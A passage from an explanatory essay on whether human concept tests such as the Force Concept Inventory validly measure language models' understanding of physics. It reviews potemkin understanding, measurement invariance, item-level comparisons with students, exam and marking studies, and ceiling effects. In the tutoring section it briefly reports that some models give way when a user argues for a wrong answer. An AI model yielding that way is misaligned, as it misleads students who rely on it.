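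4. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, that rules out all of those misunderstandings. If an interpretation in F_h agrees with f* on every question in S, it must be f*.
5. Models' interpretations belong to another set, F_l, which may contain an f that agrees with f* on all of S but not on the rest of X. A model with such an f has potemkin understanding. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were fake facades with nothing behind them.

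Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone S is a valid test for models if models can misunderstand a concept in the same ways people can (F_l = F_h). That condition is stronger than necessary. A model can have misunderstandings that no person has, as long as each of them leads to at least one wrong answer in S. A potemkin is a misunderstanding that doesn't lower the model's score on the test, so the finding that GPT-5.2's wrong answers differ from students' is not in itself evidence of potemkin understanding. Misreading an arrow, for example, does lower the score.

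Taken literally, the definition is also so strict that a physicist who slips once in a thousand questions has an interpretation other than f*. Real tests are not perfect keystones either, since even students with full marks on the FCI sometimes missed one of Yasuda and colleagues' subquestions. The practical question is how often test-takers who pass fail elsewhere, and whether this happens more often with models than with people.

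### An invented example with cars and magnets

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a student understands Newton's third law, and students only ever get it wrong in two ways. Some think the heavier object exerts the larger force, and others think the faster-moving one does. The teacher can ask how the forces compare in three situations:

- A: A moving car hits an identical parked car.
- B: A truck and a small car collide head-on at the same speed.
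- C: Someone holds two magnets of different mass still, a few centimetres apart.

| Interpretation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's third law | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| The heavier object exerts the larger force | Equal | Unequal | Unequal |
| The faster object exerts the larger force | Unequal | Equal | Equal |
| Forces are equal only between objects that touch | Equal | Equal | Unequal |

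Questions A and B form a keystone for these students. A student who answers both correctly can't hold either misconception, but if either question were dropped, a student could pass while holding one of them.

Suppose a model follows the rule in the last row, which no student in this example believes. It gets A and B right but would fail on the magnets. The teacher could instead use A and C, which also form a keystone for the students and would catch this model. But another model might follow another strange rule that gives the right answers to A and C, and the teacher can't choose questions to exclude rules that nobody has thought of.

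The four FCI items that directly test Newton's third law all involve objects that touch. A model that applied the law only to touching objects would get all four right. There is no evidence that any model does this, but those four items couldn't reveal it if one did.

### What models did with concepts they could define

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the initial test of whether a model understood each of 32 concepts. The concepts were 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), nine concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct.

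The models then had to use the concepts. The table shows how often they failed after a correct definition.

| Task | Wrong, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 29% | 52% |

About 28% of the models' answers on the first task were wrong, but the paper reports this as 0.55. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1.

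In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

The results varied a lot by subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to write a game theory example, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed to write an example of a psychological bias. These extremes are rough because each model wrote only one example per concept.

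A model could fail these tasks because it has a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or because it has no stable idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five counterexamples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini contradicted themselves 2% of the time or less.

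Consistency alone doesn't show that a model understands the concept. The invented model with the rule about touching would never contradict itself.

A third experiment used MMLU questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and write a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then marked the answers. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. On average, the marking was wrong 31% of the time, which the paper again doubles, to 0.62.

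Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also accept its own wrong answer, which the method would miss. But the figure is a lower bound only if every mismatch comes from a misunderstanding. A mismatch might also occur because a model failed to insert an error when told to, or because it rejected a right answer over a small flaw in the reasoning, which the instructions required to be completely correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself in less than 5% of cases in the earlier experiment and 43% in this one, which suggests that the two methods measure different things.

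### How much do these experiments show?

The choice of keystone is a serious weakness because Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. This is false in mechanics. As Hestenes pointed out, far more students can state Newton's third law than understand it, so a model that states the law and then misapplies it does what most beginners do.

For this reason, FCI questions require students to apply the law. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a correct definition shows little about whether a model has the concept, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of a high score on a test made up of applications.

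Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they enlarged the keystone by also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, but this improved later performance only modestly. However, they counted the model as understanding the concept only if it then got ten more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time would get ten in a row only 35% of the time, so this measure makes fairly good models look poor.

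They also considered whether people would fail the same tasks. They think people wouldn't, and they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they chose those examples to illustrate the point, and no group of people did the tasks for comparison. Some tasks also required more than understanding the concept, such as writing an example of a paradox without any adjectives, or a game in which every payoff is a different number. For the psychological biases, three psychologists read Reddit posts and decided the correct labels by majority vote, so a model could lose a point when experts disagree.

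The models tested are also old. The near-perfect self-consistency of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 suggests that reasoning had already removed much of the inconsistency by early 2025, although both models still did poorly in the experiment with MMLU questions. In mechanics, Gemini 3 Flash made no physics errors on an inventory it couldn't have seen. The rates from 2025 are therefore a poor estimate for current models, but no newer rates are available.

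To test directly for potemkin understanding with the FCI, researchers could select models and students who get every third-law item right, then ask both groups to judge new cases, invent their own and correct faulty ones. If the students succeeded and the models failed, the models' understanding of the third law would be potemkin.

### Does the test measure the same thing in both groups?

Even without a potemkin experiment, the answers to a test can show whether it works differently for people and models. The property to check is measurement invariance, which the comparison of American and South African students also examined. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition:

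F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait the test is supposed to measure, g for the group, and F for the distribution of the answers. The equation means that among test-takers with the same level of the trait, group makes no difference to how they answer. One group may still score higher because it has more of the trait.

For a questionnaire with answers on a scale, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", psychologists often assume that each answer depends on the trait in a simple way:

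X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

X_i is the answer to item i, α_i is its starting level, and ε_i is noise. The loading λ_i measures how strongly the item reflects the trait. If the trait is extraversion and λ_i is 0.5, a person who is one unit more extraverted answers half a point higher on average. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers estimate these numbers separately for each group and test whether they differ. A weaker form of invariance requires only the loadings to be equal.

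If the numbers differ, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups. If they agree, comparing scores is more reasonable, but there may still be a misunderstanding that the test doesn't cover. The check also needs variation, so a model that gets every FCI item right leaves nothing to correlate, like the students with full marks in Halloun and Hestenes's calculations.

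It is also unclear what would count as a sample of models. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals, so counting each as a separate individual would overstate the size of the sample.

### Students and chatbots, item by item

On a test with right and wrong answers, researchers can check invariance one item at a time. They look for differential item functioning, where test-takers from two groups who do equally well on the rest of the test have different chances of getting an item right. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues did this in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), with 931 students on a 22-item school chemistry test and more than 4,800 people on the 40-item quantitative part of a university entrance exam.

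The chatbots were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.5. Each received the whole test as a PDF 20 times. Zeinfeld and colleagues then fitted this equation to every item:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the score on all the other items, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If the item works the same way in both groups, β₂ and β₃ are zero. A β₂ above zero means chatbots are more likely to get the item right than people with the same score, and β₃ allows that difference to change with the score.

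The equation flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance exam items. Some of the chemistry results show how much a similar average can hide:

| Chemistry item | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| 16, concentration after several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 17, conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |
| 19, oxidation and reduction | 37% | 80% |
| 6, particle diagrams of a solution | 92% | 48% |
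| 14, from gas volume to mass | 83% | 46% |
| 15, gas volumes under equal conditions | 78% | 37% |
| Average of all 22 items | 71% | 76% |

Two chemistry experts who examined the flagged items concluded that the chatbots did well where a fixed rule applied, even when a wrong answer choice reflected a common misconception, and badly where they had to interpret a diagram, subtle wording or a long calculation. The experts knew in advance which items favoured the chatbots, which may have influenced their conclusions.

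Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen people 50 times. The equation flagged almost nothing on the entrance exam, and on the chemistry test most of the false alarms came from three poor items, one of which was among the ten flagged earlier. This check could still miss false alarms. Twenty runs of one chatbot resemble each other far more than 20 people do, so a quirk of one model can look like a general difference between people and chatbots. A fairer check would pick six people at random and copy each one's answers 20 times.

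They also tried an older method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, and attributed its disagreement with the equation largely to noise. But the two methods gave opposite directions on all 20 flagged items, which noise is very unlikely to cause. Someone probably reversed the labels. The equation's directions match the raw percentages in the table, so this doesn't undermine the main result.

A second study tested whether models are simply better than people on the same scale. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models ran in 12 configurations, with different prompts and levels of reasoning effort, and the best got 94.8% of 839 questions right.

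The correlation between a question's difficulty for people and for the models was 0.40. García-Hidalgo simulated models that had the same strengths and weaknesses as people but were uniformly better, and the correlation was 0.63. The observed correlation was clearly lower, so a single scale of ability doesn't describe both groups well. However, the simulation depends on its assumptions, and all 12 configurations got the same 81% of the questions right, which leaves little information about what the models find difficult.

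Nobody seems to have published a check like either of these for the FCI. Such a check would probably fail on items with drawings, given how differently GPT-4o and students did on items 6 and 7. On the text items, the newest models may make too few mistakes for anyone to tell whether it would fail.

### The hidden structure of questionnaires

Most research on whether a test measures the same thing in people and models (measurement invariance) uses questionnaires about personality or attitudes. In an early comparison, *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to people and three models. They concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar traits in models, and that models may not have those traits at all.

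A high reliability coefficient doesn't guarantee that a test measures the same thing in a model as it does in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Dorner and others in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The models' answers did not form the five personality factors found in people, even where the coefficient looked healthy.

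The largest recent study gives a more mixed picture. For *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which appeared in August, researchers had 37 models answer four questionnaires, with 68 items in total, as if they were people taking a survey. They compared the loadings in the models' answers with those in people's answers. The usual measure for this is the congruence coefficient:

φ = sum of x_i y_i / √(sum of x_i² × sum of y_i²)

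Here x_i and y_i are the loadings of item i in the two groups. The coefficient is 1 if the loadings have the same pattern. It can also be fairly high by accident, so the researchers calculated the values that chance alone would produce.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The second φ is higher but is much weaker evidence of the human structure. On work performance, all 30 models whose analysis gave a usable result did significantly better than chance, so the human structure was present. On work engagement, ten models had respectable coefficients that were still within the range chance produces.

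The models' answers also distinguished less between related traits than people's did. A standard test checks whether two subscales measure different things. The models' answers failed it for 67% of the pairs on average, while people's answers failed it for four of 12. On all four questionnaires, a single general factor explained more of the models' answers than of people's. A model seems to give answers that fit one overall impression, such as a contented employee, whereas a real person might be energetic at work but not absorbed in it.

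A model's answers to a questionnaire about work are only indirect evidence about physics tests. A model that imitates survey respondents may reproduce the pattern of human answers because it has read a lot of what people write about their jobs. The questionnaire also has no right answers, unlike a physics test.

### Should researchers stop giving human tests to models?

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop giving models human tests, at least to measure human-like traits. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their view, it is a basic error to treat a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of intelligence or personality, because psychologists calibrated the test to people. The version of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 takes the same position.

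They add that a good test should put a theory at serious risk of being wrong. Personality scores often fail to do this. On one questionnaire, people average between 2.89 and 3.66 on the various traits. A model that chooses "strongly agree" every time scores exactly 3, because the test reverses the scoring of half the items. Its human-looking score would not be evidence of a human-like personality.

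The FCI does rather well by this standard. A model that always chooses the same letter, or guesses at random, gets about 20%. A score of 93% rules out both explanations, but not familiarity with the questions. So the paper's best example is a much stronger objection to personality tests than to a test with right answers.

The best reply to the position paper is that a score need not measure a hidden trait. It can simply record how many questions a model answered correctly, such as 28 of 30 on a mechanics test, whatever goes on inside the model. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should also score about 95% on another random sample from the same source, even if it has potemkins.

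Sühr and colleagues present a version of this case themselves, based on work by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because they let researchers compare methods. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image collections, the accuracy of individual models changed substantially, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. Sühr and colleagues agree that this makes benchmarks useful for ranking, but they reply that the order is stable only for models trained on the same data. A comparison between a model and people on one test may therefore not hold on another.

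The modest view that a high score shows only that a model can answer these and similar questions is sound, but it gives up most of what makes the FCI interesting. Physicists care about the 30 questions because of what the answers reveal about a student. Even the claim about similar questions needs support from new items, because the 30 are not a random sample of mechanics questions. The modest view does allow the claim that one model did better than another on the FCI under the same conditions. Calling the better model a Newtonian thinker requires the assumptions used to interpret a student's score, and those need separate evidence.

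What to use instead is less clear. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, proposed keeping the methods of psychological testing but using them to look for the abilities that explain models' own results. They cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks that found three such abilities: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. But tests written for models can have problems too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found widespread weaknesses in how developers define and measure the abilities they test.

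### Consistent answers that don't predict behaviour

A test can give stable results without measuring what it is named for. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, showed this with questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. They gave the questionnaires to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, and repeated each run five times.

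Jung and colleagues measured reliability by counting how often an answer stayed the same after they reworded the item, changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt or reversed the order of the options. For comparison, 150 people in the United States answered the original and reworded items. The models were acceptably consistent when the wording or punctuation changed, but much less so when the options were reversed. The researchers call the overall reliability moderate.

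They then compared each model's scores with its behaviour on a related task:

| Questionnaire | Task | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for men and women | Differences in stereotyped words |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Whether white users got better-off areas |
| Moral values | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Whether the advice followed each value |

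The questionnaires had decent reliability, and their scores were related to each other roughly as they are in people, which is a respectable sign of validity. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models that rejected prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more bias in their letters or recommendations.

The negative correlations may be partly noise. With 17 models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations stronger than about 0.48 in either direction, and Jung and colleagues describe theirs as ranging from weak to strong. The measures of behaviour are also imperfect, since counting stereotyped words is a crude way to detect sexism in a letter. The finding that none of the three tests showed the expected positive relationship is more secure.

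Training models to reject openly prejudiced statements may change their answers to a questionnaire without removing subtler patterns of prejudice from the letters they write. Something similar could happen with a physics test if training improved a model's answers to familiar conceptual questions more than its use of the same ideas in other work.

How well a test predicts a model's behaviour also seems to depend on how specific its questions are. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a broad personality test with questions about a model's intention to do one particular thing, using 11 leading models and four tasks. Within a single conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do for people, while the personality test did not. In separate conversations, the specific questions still predicted some behaviours,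 but not those that depend heavily on context.

The FCI uses specific questions that require a model to compare two forces, not to rate its own skill at comparing them. A model's FCI score is therefore less likely to be completely unrelated to its behaviour than its score on a sexism questionnaire. But choosing the right option about a truck and a car is a different task from solving a physics problem or explaining one to a student, and the FCI score alone can't show how well a model does either.

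## What does the score predict about physics beyond the test?

So far, published scores have been poor predictors of how models do on other physics tasks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same on the FCI (77% and 76%), but GPT-4o lost more than three times as many marks as GPT-5.1 on 15 university physics questions with diagrams. Researchers have also tested models on competition problems and on marking, but usually without checking whether an inventory score would have predicted the results. The FCI is also now too easy to separate the strongest models from good ones.

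### A whole physics course in 2023

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the FCI and a range of assessments from a course he had taught at Michigan State University. He graded its work much as he would a student's.

| Assessment | Weight in the course grade | ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|
| Force Concept Inventory | none | 60% |
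| Homework, 76 problems | 20% | 55% |
| Questions answered during a lecture | 5% | 93% |
| Programming | 5% | 120%, with a bonus |
| Final exam in mechanics | 70% | 47% |

The course score is therefore

0.20 × 55 + 0.05 × 93 + 0.05 × 120 + 0.70 × 47 = 54.55

This would have earned a grade of 1.5 out of 4.0, enough for credit but below the 2.0 average that students need to graduate.

ChatGPT's FCI score of 60% is close to its course score of 55%, but this is partly luck. The course score depends mostly on the exam, and scores on the individual parts of the course range from 47% to 120%. Some of these scores are also generous. ChatGPT got 10 of the 12 lecture questions right, and the course gave 60% credit even for wrong answers. On the programming exercise that Kortemeyer describes, it succeeded after he pointed out two mistakes.

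The FCI also doesn't test arithmetic, which was ChatGPT's main weakness. ChatGPT made calculation errors on 25 of the 51 numerical homework problems and often repeated them after Kortemeyer corrected it. Its homework scores ranged from 36% in special relativity to 68% in thermodynamics, and he attributed the differences mainly to the mathematics, especially square roots. On the exam, five answers were wrong only because of the arithmetic, and five others were right despite flawed reasoning. Teachers have little reason to worry that the FCI omits arithmetic, because a student who understands forces can normally use a calculator.

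### Physics Olympiad problems

*Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with secondary-school students in the German Physics Olympiad. The models answered six mechanics problems, worth 48 points in total, 20 times each. Tschisgale and colleagues chose problems that depend little on pictures and removed the essential illustrations from two of them.

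Both models outscored the students on average. The paper reports the difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

GPT-4o's advantage over the students had an effect size between 0.87 and 1.25, depending on the prompt, and o1-preview's was 2.28. By the usual conventions, these range from large to huge.

The figures are probably too high because of how Tschisgale and colleagues calculated the students' total scores. The problems came from different years and stages of the competition, so few students, if any, had tried all six. The researchers therefore built artificial exam papers by drawing one solution at random for each problem. A real student who does well on one problem tends to do well on others, and mixing different people's answers removes this pattern. The artificial totals vary less than real students' totals would,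 which makes d too large but doesn't affect the averages.

The results for single problems avoid this difficulty. With the same general instructions, o1-preview did significantly better than the students on five of the six problems, and GPT-4o did so on three. Solutions to four of the problems were public before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been trained on them. Of the other two, o1-preview clearly beat the students on an easy problem about pulling a sled but not on a harder one about the Doppler effect.

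The gap between the two models is more useful for judging the FCI. GPT-4o and the later version of o1 both got every answer right on the items that don't require a drawing, which make up more than half of the test. But on the Olympiad problems, o1-preview outscored GPT-4o by an effect size of d = 1.88 with the same instructions, a difference that didn't show up on those FCI items.

GPT-4o's error on a problem about a helicopter on Mars suggests why, since a one-step question about weight and gravity would probably not have exposed it. Most of its solutions correctly calculated the weaker gravity on Mars but left it out of the comparison with Earth, and some assumed the helicopter weighs the same on both planets. Lift is proportional to air density and to the square of the rotor's frequency, so ignoring the weaker gravity makes the frequency needed on Mars about 1.6 times too high.

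### University problems and successive models

At University College London, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues tested several generations of models for *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026). The questions covered classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, and most required calculation. Each model attempted every question three times, and people marked the solutions with a mark scheme. The last column gives results for a separate set of 15 new questions across the three subjects, all of which require a diagram.

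| Model | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism | Questions with diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 56% | 83% |
| o1 | 90% | 95% | 78% | not tested |
| o3-mini | 99% | 99% | 91% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 98% | 97% | not tested |

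No students answered these questions for comparison, so the percentages don't show how the models would rank in a class. Scores in electromagnetism rose partly because the set of questions changed. The last four models answered only 18 of the 30 text questions, and those 18 didn't include a circuit problem on which the 2024 models had scored between 12% and 15%.

Even so, GPT-5.1's inventory scores would have been a very poor predictor of its exam marks. It scored 76% on the FCI and 57% on the electricity and magnetism inventory, but 99% and 98% on much more advanced problems in the same subjects. That combination would be very odd in a student. The likely explanation is that Deutsch and Oca used screenshots and single-letter answers, whereas Donaldson and colleagues asked for step-by-step solutions.

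The circuit problem also shows that a missed picture item can reveal little about a model's physics. Early models that had to work from text alone put resistors on the wrong branches and then calculated with the wrong circuit. When Donaldson and colleagues gave models a version with the diagram, Gemini 3 Pro got full marks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still made small errors about how the parts were connected. In a mechanics question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated a horizontal force on an object on a slope as parallel to the slope, as it is in many textbook problems, and so solved a different problem.

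### Marking physics work

It is natural to assume that a model that can solve a problem can also mark someone else's solution. In early 2025, o1 was a clear exception. It had earned between 78% and 95% on the university problems, but when Donaldson and colleagues had it mark GPT-4o's solutions with the official mark scheme, its marks followed this line:

mark from o1 = 88.3 + 0.106 × mark from a person

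o1 would give about 88% to a solution that a person considered worthless and about 99% to a perfect one. Gemini 3 Pro would give about 10% and 100%, which is close to the human scale. Part of this improvement may come from the procedure, since o1 marked three solutions at once and Gemini 3 Pro marked one at a time.

Whether marking works also depends on the kind of task, as Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They checked whether the models put pieces of work in the same order as human markers. The usual measure is the rank correlation:

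ρ = 1 − 6 × sum of d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pieces and d is the difference between the two ranks of each piece. Suppose five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks, and a marker gives the same five marks in reverse order. The marker's average and spread match those of the deserved marks exactly, but ρ is −1.

| Work to mark | Help given to the models | ρ with human marks |
|---|---|---|
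| 771 answers to university exam questions | none | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions | none | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same answers | correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| The same answers | false solution | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| 55 sets of five short essays | none | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| 1,400 scientific plots, three models only | scoring scale and the code notebook | 0.84 to 0.91 |

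The five models ranked the answers they marked on structured questions fairly well, but sometimes they all accepted the same wrong number. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The correct value is about 28 million newtons, but the answer being marked gave about 4.2 million because it included only the weight of the water and left out the pressure of the air above it. All five models gave it full marks, while the human reference mark was zero. The models made 13 such unanimous errors among the 1,151 answers, and two when they had the correct solution.

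A false solution harmed the marking more, raising the average error of the five models' combined marks from 13% to 32% of the available marks. In five cases, every model gave zero to a completely correct answer because it didn't match the false solution, even though the models may well have been able to solve the problems themselves.

The essay results are harder to interpret, because the human markers barely agreed with one another. Their average rank correlation was 0.054. By a standard formula, the average mark from five such people has a reliability of only

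(5 × 0.054) / (1 + 4 × 0.054) = 0.22

Even a marker who perfectly judged whatever the five have in common would reach a correlation of only about 0.47 (the square root of 0.22). The models fell well below this, though the test left little room for a high correlation. When Yeadon and colleagues added sample essays with their marks, the error of the combined marks fell from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, less than the typical difference between two human markers. But ρ was still only 0.03. The samples brought the models' marks roughly in line with the marks people give, but didn't make the models better at telling good essays from bad ones.

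GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not students, wrote all the answers to the structured questions, so Yeadon and colleagues treat the agreement on those answers as an upper limit for real classes. They had the marking models give a mark without reasoning first, which may have lowered the agreement.

Two of these markers have scores on the unpublished relative-motion inventory, where Gemini 3 Pro got 89% and GPT-5.2 got 73% with reasoning off. Gemini 3 Pro was somewhat better at ranking the school and textbook answers and the plots. GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead on the university exams, but that difference could be due to chance. Two models are too few to establish a relationship, but Gemini 3 Pro's 16-point lead on the inventory didn't come with a comparable lead in marking.

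### Tutoring

A tutor has to work out what a student is thinking and disagree when the student is wrong, neither of which is needed to answer a multiple-choice question. Dunlap and colleagues found that some models give way when a user argues for a wrong answer. The effect of the false solutions suggests that a model might also be misled if a student shows it an incorrect answer key. A model's stated confidence is not a reliable sign of whether it is right.

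Yeadon and colleagues cite encouraging earlier work in which about 70% of AI-written feedback on conceptual physics questions needed little or no human correction. Tschisgale and colleagues suggest that students try a problem alone before comparing their work with a model's solution. They add that a student without a solid grasp of the physics may not notice a subtle error.

None of these results measures whether students learn anything from a model. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign students to a model or to another form of teaching, then test them without the model. The FCI would be a useful test for those students. A good result would be evidence about one particular tutor, including its instructions and teaching materials, and might not carry over to another chatbot with the same FCI score.

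### The ceiling problem

A test can't rank people or models that all get nearly everything right. Suppose one model answers any FCI question correctly 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their expected scores are 29.7 and 29.97 out of 30, and the weaker one gets full marks in 74% of attempts. The difference is much larger in a 300-step calculation where each step is as easy as an FCI question and a single mistake ruins the result. If the models don't check their work, the weaker one succeeds about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300) and the stronger one about 74%.

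The university questions have already reached this point. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model built for speed and low cost, scored 100% in quantum mechanics, slightly more than the newer and larger Gemini 3 Pro. Donaldson and colleagues rightly attribute this to the test's ceiling.

Some AI systems now do research far beyond any of these tests. One from OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the basis of modern particle physics, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), a committee of five experts, report on the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. A computer had checked the logic, so the committee concentrated on whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. As Douglas and colleagues explained in an earlier statement, this meant comparing the definitions in the computer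 proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The original theorem was a bit too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the proof depends on.

A test of first-term mechanics can't measure the difference between this system and a model that only does well in an introductory course. If both took the FCI, a difference of a few points in their scores would probably come from the drawings.

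An easy test can still reveal faults. If a strong model misses a question that most students get right, a user learns something about where the model is unreliable, though finding the cause takes more work.

### What a study of prediction would need

To find out whether the score predicts anything, researchers would have to give an inventory to many models under the same conditions and compare the scores with another measure of what the models do. The closest result so far comes from Donaldson and colleagues, who used exam problems instead of an inventory. They compared how well models solved text problems with how large their errors were when marking flawed handwritten solutions. The correlation was −0.68, so better solvers tended to make smaller marking errors. But the comparison included at most five models, and with five, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the correlation is stronger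 than about 0.88 in either direction.

Testing whether FCI scores predict exam marks requires many models, because even a thousand conversations with one model give only one point on the graph. If ten models showed a correlation of 0.6 between the two, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.05 to 0.89. With 50 models, it would run from 0.39 to 0.75.

Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so FCI scores could rise together with marking skill even if neither had much to do with the other. Researchers would have to check whether the FCI adds anything to a general measure of ability. For a test score x, an outcome y and general ability z, the correlation that remains is

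r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose FCI scores correlate with marking skill at 0.70, and general ability correlates with FCI scores at 0.85 and with marking skill at 0.80. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between FCI scores and marking skill is only 0.06. A researcher who already knew a model's general ability would learn almost nothing more about its marking skill from its FCI score.

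The models would also have to differ enough on the inventory. A correlation of 0.8 across all models would drop to about 0.26 in a group of top models whose scores vary only a fifth as much. A study of the leading models of 2026 could therefore find no relationship only because they all score close to 100%. Including older and smaller models or using a harder inventory would help.

A study of what the score predicts should measure outcomes separate from the test, such as how well a model solves new exam problems, how well it marks real students' work, or what students learn from it. The people who judge these outcomes shouldn't know the model's inventory scores. Text and picture items should be scored separately, because the two scores may predict different things. The researchers should then use the results to predict how later models will perform, and publish the predictions before testing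 those models.
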